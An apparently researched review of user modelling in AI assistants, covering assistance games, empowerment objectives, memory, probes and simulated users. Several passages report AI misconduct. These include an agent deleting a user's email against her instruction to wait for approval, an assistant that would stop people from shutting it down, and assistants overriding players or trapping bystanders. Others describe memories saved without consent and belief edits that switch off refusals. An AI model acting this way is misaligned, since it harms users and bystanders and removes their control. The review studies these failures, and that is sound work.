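AssistanceZero separates predicting the user's goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves before choosing each move. Simulating an assistance game requires a model of the user's behaviour and goal, so a neural network is trained to predict the user's next action and the type of block they want at each location. AssistanceZero uses these predictions to estimate the reward of different sequences of actions. Since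 the network predicts the intended house block by block, it never has to list the possible houses.

The assistant practised with a simulated builder that combined reward-seeking with imitation of real players. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others trained more like current language models. One predicted the builder's next action and took it when confident, like a code-completion tool. The other started from the same predictor and learned to imitate a human expert who had acted as the assistant.

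| Assistant | Blocks the simulated builder placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Completes the builder's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

In one study, 16 people each built the same house alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often broke the remaining ones.

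This is good evidence that an assistant can stay uncertain about a complicated goal and still be useful. The comparison with imitation is less convincing, because the expert was recorded in only nine sessions. The participants were all copying an assigned house, so the study doesn't show how the assistant would treat someone who changed the design halfway through. AssistanceZero also returns to a fixed model of the user, as in Fern's version of the game, so it inherits the problems of misspecified user models.

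### Whether a question is worth asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language-model assistants that receive ambiguous requests. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

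In the off-switch example, a perfect answer raises the expected reward from 0 to 1.2 when the probability that the action is good is 0.6, but only from 1.75 to 1.9 when that probability is 0.95. If the time and attention a question takes are worth 0.5 to the user, the assistant should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second. REVOIR lets the user set this value, which gives them some direct control over how often the assistant consults them.

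On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. When users could correct an answer afterwards with little effort, REVOIR often calculated no benefit from asking first. The users in these tests were language models, and real people may find corrections more tiresome than was assumed in the simulation. REVOIR plans only one exchange ahead because exact planning is still intractable in this setting.

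### How much can anyone guarantee?

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a user and an assistant who play $T$ rounds and have to learn how to work together. In each round, the user observes their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only that action, responds, and then learns the reward they share. The measure of failure is *assistance regret*:

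$$\alpha\cdot(\text{reward of the best fixed pair of policies})-(\text{reward they actually received})$$

At $\alpha=1$, the players have to match the best pair of policies in hindsight. The number of pairs grows very quickly, reaching about 30 billion with ten possible preferences and five actions each for the user and the assistant.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee, for $\alpha=1-1/e$, or about 63%. The user's algorithm rarely changes its strategy, which gives the assistant's algorithm time to adapt. Total regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round below the 63% level shrinks towards zero. If the user and assistant start with a shared code that links sequences of user actions to assistant policies, the bound improves to $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,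 the bound on the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every game unless RP = NP, which would contradict a widely held belief about which problems computers can solve quickly. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better on a particular task.

For user agency, the assumptions matter more than the percentage. The guarantee holds only if the user also follows a suitable algorithm, which real people don't. The user's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game begins. If later preferences can depend on what the assistant did earlier, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits to learning the best assistance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover recommenders that change their users'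 tastes.

### Giving the user a way to correct the assistant

Some assistance games are much easier. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a class of them in which the user can reveal any goal with a single action. In the paper's example, a user and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible goal, the "wide" shape, needs both new blocks at the side. Another, the "tall" shape, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

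A literal robot assumes that the user places any block that helps, without thinking about what it reveals. A user who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape does so half the time. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in the wide shape. After a block at the side, its belief rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=0.33$$

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the user starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Whatever the user does, they get the tall shape. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below a third, even if it assumes that the user never makes a mistake.

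A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the user has thought about how a literal robot would respond. Someone who wants the tall shape does slightly better by starting on top, since that move is unambiguous. The robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape, and completes that shape whatever its initial belief.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own action and the user loses nothing by signalling. The office-supplies example doesn't meet the second condition, because the user had to give up 0.02 to teach the robot. The method also needs an extension for cases where one action suits several goals.

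Critics have objected that pragmatic robots depend on users who deliberately signal their goals. In the block example, suppose 80% of users want the tall shape and none of them think about signalling. Half of those 80% start at the side, so the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape for 40% of all users. The literal robot fails only the 20% who want the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the user does, whether or not its user model is accurate. Users who want the tall shape can learn to start on top, while users of the literal robot can do nothing to get the wide shape. The pragmatic robot therefore gives users more power over the outcome, even when it makes more mistakes at first. The researchers tested this only in the block example, without real users.

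### What if there is no fixed reward to learn?

All of these methods assume that the user has a reward function for the assistant to discover. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that people often have no such function. Someone may choose one option over another out of conviction, on a whim, to fit in, or because they misunderstood the question, and recording more choices can't settle which of these should count. Spizzirri also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, loyalty and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single function can rank every outcome.

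The objection is weak for a task like copying a blueprint, where the number of correct blocks is a reasonable score, and stronger for one like choosing care for a parent, where a person has to weigh safety against independence. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and aims the argument mainly at more autonomous systems.

Benavoli and colleagues show that forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare can also reduce their control. Someone in this position may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and an assistant that assumes a single reward will treat the inconsistency as error. Suppose a fifth of a user's recorded choices were of this kind and the assistant counted half of them as mistakes, giving an estimated error rate of 10%. In the off-switch example with a probability of 0.95, an assistant with this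 estimate would act without asking, although the user has never misjudged an action.

One proposal is to let users say that they can't choose, and to represent what they want with several utility functions. Suppose option X scores 9.5 for safety and 3.1 for independence, Y scores 9.1 and 8.9, and Z scores 7.3 and 1.8. The assistant can rule out Z, which is worse than the others on both counts. X is safer but Y gives more independence, so the assistant has no basis for choosing between them and should leave the choice to the user.

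This makes learning harder because the assistant has to infer several functions from the same choices. The exact belief also has no convenient form, so Benavoli and colleagues approximate it. In their illustrations, where a single number describes each option, they used 30 comparisons to learn one utility function and 100 choices to learn two.

Acting on incomplete preferences is difficult as well. Spizzirri points out that the assistant must eventually do one thing, so it has to weight the utilities, pick arbitrarily or ask the user. Weighting brings back the single ranking that the method was meant to avoid. Asking keeps the decision with the user, but it is impractical for thousands of decisions, and a device as fast as the magnetic pen can't ask at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead tries to help without inferring a goal, by bringing users quickly to points where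 they have many choices.

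## Empowerment: helping by widening what the user can bring about

Empowerment measures how much influence a user's actions can have over what happens next. An assistant can increase it without guessing the user's goal, for example by unlocking doors when it doesn't know which room the user wants to enter. Researchers introduced the measure in 2005 to explain how animals and robots might choose what to do when they have no particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own even when they have no bottle to open.

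### Counting what the user can bring about

Empowerment in a state $s$ is the greatest possible *mutual information* between the user's actions and a later state:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(h)} I(h;s')=\max_{p(h)}\big[H(s')-H(s'\mid h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is an action or sequence of actions by the user, $s'$ is the state some steps later, and $H$ is entropy in bits. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the user's actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions $p(h)$ over the user's actions, so empowerment measures what the user could do, regardless of what they are likely to do.

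If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the user can reach. Suppose someone in a powered wheelchair steers from a corridor into one of several rooms.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Four open doors | 2 |
| Two open doors | 1 |
| Two open doors, and the wheelchair goes the wrong way 5% of the time | 0.71 |
| Two open doors, and the wheelchair goes the wrong way 27% of the time | 0.16 |
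| The wheelchair ignores the joystick and drives to the kitchen | 0 |

An assistant can therefore raise empowerment by opening up new outcomes or by making the controls more reliable. Taking the user to the kitchen doesn't raise it, even if they wanted to go there. The measure accounts for the wheelchair's errors but not the user's, so someone who pushes the joystick the wrong way by mistake has as much empowerment as someone who never does.

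The assistant still needs a model of what the user can do, though not of what they want. In an example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the user, and two of the others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the user 1 bit of empowerment, no more than opening two doors that lead to different places. To work this out, the robot needs information about the user's size, the movements they can make and where each door leads.

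### Adding empowerment to the assistant's reward

AvE stands for "Assistance via Empowerment". Du and colleagues train an assistant by trial and error on the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal E_{\text{user}}$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the user's empowerment.

The first comparison of this approach with goal inference used a grid world, where blocks trapped a simulated user who was trying to reach a goal square. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The results below are from 100 trials with the user at the centre of the grid and a block on each side.

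| Assistant | User reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from a short list that omits the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inference assistant failed when it put a block on the user's true goal. The user then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant would have cleared the block because the block limited where the user could go. But when the list of possible goals was short and correct, the goal-inference assistant got the user to the goal in about half as many steps as the empowerment assistant.

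Calculating empowerment for a craft that moves continuously takes too long while someone is playing, so Du and colleagues use a faster proxy for Lunar Lander. The computer simulates ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measures the variance of the craft's final positions. Random disturbances to the craft also increase this variance, so the proxy is reliable only if such noise is small and similar everywhere.

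They added this bonus to Reddy and colleagues' method, which learns from the player's inputs without an explicit model of the user. The table gives the percentage of successful landings for four simulated players, each paired with the best assistant of each type.

| Simulated player | Alone | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
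| Steers but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each type of assistant, in varied order. They landed in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a significant difference. They also found parts of the task easier with the assistant that had the bonus. Their ratings of whether they had enough control were higher too (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. They commented that the assistant kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters.

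The assistant's original reward already included landing between the flags, so the study shows that adding empowerment can improve a task reward, but not that empowerment can replace one. When Du and colleagues set the weight $c$ too high, the assistant overrode the player and hovered. Landing limits where the craft can still go, so an assistant rewarded mostly for empowerment can earn more by preventing it.

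### Measuring the influence users actually have

Random simulated actions are a poor guide in complicated tasks, where most possible actions are useless to the user. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead measures *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the user's actual actions and later states. For example, a user who can go through either of two open doors but goes left 90% of the time has an empowerment of 1 bit and an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits.

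Their assistant learns from recordings of itself and the user acting together. One neural network turns the current state and both players' actions into a list of numbers, another does the same without the user's action, and a third does it for a later state. Training makes the lists match when the later state really followed and differ when it didn't. The difference between the two matching scores then approximates, up to a constant, the reward

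$$r=\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a,h)}{P(s^+\mid s,a)}$$

where $a$ is the assistant's action and $s^+$ a later state. If the user is equally likely to choose either of two doors, knowing their choice raises the probability of the room they enter from 0.5 to 1, and the reward is 1 bit. If the wheelchair ignores them, the probability doesn't change and the reward is 0. The networks are an implicit model of how this user's actions shape the future.

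Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. The user was a program trained to imitate people. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the user's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| AvE | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
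| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the more informative comparison, because the other two methods did no better in most cases. Effective empowerment beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. In one kitchen, the assistant followed the user's lead instead of finishing a dish by itself. It waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full.

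Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the user's average reward. The proof assumes a noisily rational user whose possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and most people don't fit that description. They didn't test the method with real users, and it works only if the assistant can observe the user's actions.

### Stopping where the user's decisions begin

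A coding assistant can write ten correct lines and then guess wrongly what the program should do next, leaving the user to find and delete the mistake. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis and colleagues train assistants to stop before that point. Their method, Empower, cuts existing programs at random places and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the text after each cut is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold of $2^{-\eta}$.

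For example, suppose the next three pieces of text complete a standard loop, so the model gives each a probability of 0.95. The user could do several things inside the loop, so the model gives the fourth piece a probability of 0.3. The combined probability is 0.86 after three pieces and 0.26 after four. With $\eta=0.32$ the threshold is 0.80, so the training example ends after the third piece and leaves the fourth to the user.

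Predictability is linked to empowerment because the mutual information between the user's next piece of text and the finished program can't exceed the entropy of that piece. Predictable text therefore gives the user little influence, and they lose little by letting the assistant write it. However, a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, and a predictable default may be the one choice the user should have thought about.

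The user model here is the language model that estimates predictability. Its only input is the program so far, so it represents a typical programmer rather than the actual user. Another language model generated the training programs.

In tests on 554 programming problems with a simulated programmer, the gain from Empower depended on which models were paired. With one pairing, the programmer solved 17.6% of problems with Empower and 7.0% with the best alternative. With another, the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

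Eighteen people then worked on a programming problem with Empower and with an untrained assistant that wrote at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per user | 208 | 333 |
| Average length (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
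| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Of the 18 participants, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more. But its suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's, so people may have preferred shorter suggestions, regardless of where they stopped. The version they used also had $\eta=4$, which lowers the threshold to 0.06. In the example above, the training text would continue past two choices, each with a probability of 0.3, before it stopped. The study therefore shows that people like a more restrained assistant, but it is weaker evidence that this one left the decisions to them.

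### When more options are no help

Empowerment measures how many outcomes a user can bring about, whether or not the user wants them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a user with four possible goals and three steps to act. One interface lets the user reach any of the goals. The other blocks all four but offers seven switches that do nothing useful. The useful interface allows 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits, because the user reaches one of four goals at one of three times, or none. With the switches, the user has eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven or wait), which makes 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the interface that blocks every goal.

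Empowerment can also be high when the user reliably gets the wrong outcome. If someone secretly swapped left and right on the wheelchair, its user would still have the full 1 bit of empowerment but would end up in the wrong room every time.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does refer to goals:

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

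$C_g$ is the probability that the user would reach goal $g$ if they were pursuing it, discounted for delay. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours goals that the user can reach reliably. The useless switches and the swapped wheelchair would both score badly, provided the list of goals contains what people want. If the list treated every position of the switches as a goal, the switches would score well again.

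This measure also allows for the user's mistakes. Ordinary empowerment rises with every option added to a menu, but a noisily rational user picks the wrong item more often as the menu grows. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$. With their suggested $\zeta=2$, this is two options for a user with $\beta=1$ and 19 for a user with $\beta=3$. The assistant would also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In one example, it asks once when the user errs 10% of the time. It would also often stop people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. These predictions come from small theoretical models.

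Heitzig and Potham's assistant does not have to infer which goal a user has, but it must predict how a user with each possible goal would behave. It therefore still needs much of the user model that empowerment was meant to avoid.

A harder problem is that people often want to close off options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child and can then take fewer kinds of holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might discourage them. It might also discourage a user from blocking distracting websites, or a pilot from landing. Effective empowerment doesn't solve this, because it depends on variety in the user's actions. Someone who always goes through the left-hand door has an effective empowerment of 0, even if the assistant has served them perfectly.

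Keeping options open makes more sense when the user hasn't yet decided. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown task, but only if the world has a finite number of states and no kind of task is more likely than another. Wheelchairs and drones don't meet the first condition, because their states vary continuously.

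### Whose options?

An assistant that opens a path for its user can block someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*), using small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They count the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

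| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any decrease, so an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders could score near 50%. The 96% is much harder to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and so froze the bystander. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's options assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them. The amount of harm to the bystander thus seems to have depended on how the assistant modelled them.

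The empowerment assistant still did harm in some layouts. In one, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the round. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not benefit the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a busy building.

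A plain sum allows a large gain for the user to outweigh a bystander's loss. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that limits this:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i}$$

where $I_i$ is the power of person $i$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects whoever has least. Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each and $\xi=1$, so that $P=0$. If the assistant takes away the bystander's only bit, $P$ stays below 0 however much power the user gains. With a plain sum, any gain of more than 1 bit for the user would have justified it.

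## User models in language-model assistants and agents

Unlike a magnetic pen or a moving car, a language-model assistant can ask its user what they want. But each question interrupts the user, and an assistant that asked about everything would save them no work. At each step, the assistant has to choose between acting, asking and waiting.

### Act, ask or wait

The usual analysis of this choice predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The estimate came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

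Horvitz's rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is its value averaged over what the user might want. Suppose acting is worth +1 if the user wants it and −3 if they don't, asking costs 0.2, and waiting is worth 0. If the user wants the action with probability $p$ and always answers correctly, then

$$EU(\text{ask})=p-0.2,\qquad EU(\text{act})=p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

| Probability that the user wants it | Wait | Ask | Act | Best option |
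|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −2.60 | wait |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.00 | ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | act |

Asking beats waiting above a probability of 0.2, and acting beats asking only above 0.93. An assistant that couldn't ask would act above 0.75.

The second threshold depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. If the worst outcome is an unwanted calendar window, worth −0.5, the assistant should act above 0.6. If it might delete the only copy of a file, worth −30, it should act only above 0.993. With the original values for acting, asking is never the best option if the penalty for asking a question is 0.75 or more.

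LookOut's users could enter their own values for these outcomes or set the two thresholds directly, which gave them some control over how much initiative the program took. The program also did less when its confidence was lower. For example, if it couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar to the right week and left the rest to the user. Because people spent longer reading long messages before scheduling anything, LookOut waited longer before offering help with them.

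The calculation is reliable only if the probability is accurate. If an assistant estimates 0.95 but the true probability is 0.8, it will act for an average gain of 0.2 when asking would have gained 0.6.

An assistant that is present all day can also wait in several ways. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, distinguishes between monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining. In its example, an agent notices at once that something urgent has gone wrong at the user's workplace, that relatives are writing about a school event, and that the user has been sitting still for hours. The work problem should come first and the school messages can wait, unless one is about a child on the way to hospital. The right order depends on the user's commitments, so the assistant needs a model of the user even to decide when to stay silent.

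### Profiles that users can read

Chatbots keep part of their user model as text. ChatGPT, for example, stores short notes about a person and uses them in later conversations. Users can read, change and delete these notes, which is the main advantage of an explicit model.

Users rarely decide what goes into an assistant's memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had requested their own data and donated it. They found no request to remember anything in 96% of cases. They searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 95%, for 7,051 memory updates. The second paper contrasts this with OpenAI's help page, which told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

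About half the entries that Dash and colleagues studied (52%) contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asked, yet 35% of participants had health-related entries. A language model did the labelling, and its labels for personal data matched human ones only 74% of the time. Most entries (84%) came directly from something the user had said, so the notes were mostly faithful, but users may not have wanted the system to keep them.

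In terms of Horvitz's calculation, ChatGPT usually acts without asking when it saves a memory. This is reasonable for a harmless note that the user can delete later, but harder to justify for a health detail, particularly if the user never opens the list of saved memories. Participants interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted more control at the moment of saving, and one suggested that the system show each update and ask for approval. Another participant's assistant kept changing code to fit a requirement from the beginning of the conversation, and the participant could stop this only by starting again in "a completely new environment".

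### Guesses inside the network

Deleting every stored note doesn't remove the whole user model. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes stored memories from inferences, which go beyond what the user has explicitly said. Some inferences never appear as text. They affect the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word, which an ordinary user can't read.

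Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried to make this hidden part visible. They studied Llama-2-Chat, an open model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". They trained a *linear probe* for each category. Each probe multiplies the numbers in one layer of the network by weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The probes identified the assigned attribute in 94% to 98% of new conversations.

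Chen and colleagues changed the chatbot's guess about the user by adding a fixed list of numbers, representing an attribute such as "higher status", to the network's activity while it wrote its answer. They tested 30 questions for each attribute with opposite settings. Another language model could tell which answer belonged to which kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases. Some effects were hard to predict. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

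The researchers then built a dashboard that showed the four guesses beside the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). Participants valued the controls most when a guess was wrong. One man had been getting suggestions for dresses because the system had guessed he was a woman. He also asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set the status to low. A woman who got better answers after she set her gender to male said it made her sad that the better setting "didn't actually match my profile".

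Participants reported a greater sense of control, and they also gained some actual control, since changing the system's guesses about them changed its answers. However, the group was small and highly educated, and five people were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred about them.

### Does the chatbot really have a user model?

Later work has weakened part of the evidence. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only the wording of the same conversations, without access to the network, was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The probes' high accuracy therefore can't show that the network has formed a model of its user, because the conversations were designed to contain obvious clues. A classifier trained on conversations from one language model and tested on another's was right only 76% to 90% of the time, so some of the clues were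 specific to the model that wrote them.

The experiments that changed the answers by pushing the network's activity in a certain direction are better evidence, but they don't show what normally drives its answers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a probe can read an attribute that doesn't affect the output.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoid the artificial clues by studying what a model infers from conversations that nobody wrote to display an attribute. They first ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives to each answer. These probabilities are what they call its beliefs, which may be wrong about the actual person. They then take the network's activity $h$ after the conversation and train two matrices, $A$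 and $B$:

$$v=A\,h,\qquad \tilde h_{\text{copy}}=h_{\text{copy}}+B\,v$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the model's activity into 128 numbers, $v$. A second matrix, $B$, writes these numbers into a copy of the model, which receives the questions but not the conversation. Training adjusts both matrices until the copy gives the same answers as the original. The copy gets all its information about the user through $v$, so researchers can read and change the beliefs about the user there.

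The training data combined about 27,000 real conversations with 31,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one of the three models tested, editing $v$ changed the targeted belief 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the same kind of edit to the full activity and 13% for a random edit. Holmov and colleagues also tried probes trained on explicit statements about the user. On a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1, these probes scored 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the team's own method scored 0.67. A dashboard built from staged conversations might therefore often mislead its users.

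Two of their findings would complicate such a dashboard further. Editing one belief also changed each of the others 37% of the time on average, so a user who corrected their age might unknowingly alter the system's guess about their education. Editing the model's belief about the user's intent also changed whether it refused the same harmful request. A company that let users edit this belief would let them switch off some of the model's refusals, so it has a reason to prevent them from editing part of the user model.

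### Training against simulated users

Many language models learn from ratings of single replies, which tends to discourage questions. A confident answer usually looks more helpful than "which format do you need?", even if the question would lead to a better result three turns later. CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, describe, addresses this by rating a reply according to where the conversation goes next:

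$$MR(m)=\mathbb E\big[R(\text{whole conversation})\mid \text{reply } m\big]$$

To estimate this average, a second language model plays the user. It receives a goal, such as an article to reproduce, and continues the conversation from each candidate reply. The reward $R$ is task success plus a rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation. The method plans over a horizon, using a simulated user instead of an equation to predict how the user responds.

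In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model assumed that the function should convert everything to lower case and drop common words. CollabLLM asked the user about such choices before writing the code, and its code passed every test.

Training also made the model ask for clarification more often. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the model it started from, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a question burdens the user and how many requests are ambiguous. With 201 people writing documents, the trained model did better overall. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner.

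Other studies give reasons to doubt that a role-playing language model is a good substitute for a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks that researchers normally run with simulated customers, and compared these people with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the real ones and more alike. They tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake they tried something else without objecting. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

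This matters for user agency as well as accuracy, because an assistant trained with users who rarely object gets little feedback about when it has assumed too much.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulated user affects the finished assistant. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and had 283 people compare the results.

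| Comparison | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Trained with a role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 51% |
| Trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, against the untrained assistant | 58% |
| Trained with the simulator that had learned from real messages, against the one trained with a role-playing model | 57% |

The first result is no better than chance. In automated tests, a larger role-playing model didn't help either, but a larger simulator based on real messages did help. The advantage of real messages was greatest for creative writing and disappeared for mathematics and programming, where the user's reactions matter less.

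CollabLLM did improve results for real people, although it was trained with a role-playing model. It used a different assistant, reward and tasks from Suh and colleagues' comparison, so role-playing may be good enough for a narrow task such as drafting a document. Suh and colleagues' comparison is more informative about the simulators because it varied only the simulator. Its result agrees with the experience of robot designers, whose assistants often failed with users unlike those in training.

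### What the user wants and what the user has allowed

By late 2026, personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse were working in people's real accounts, where a wrong guess can do more damage than a badly written paragraph. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was much larger than the one she had tested it on, and the agent apparently lost her instruction when it condensed its working memory. It began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

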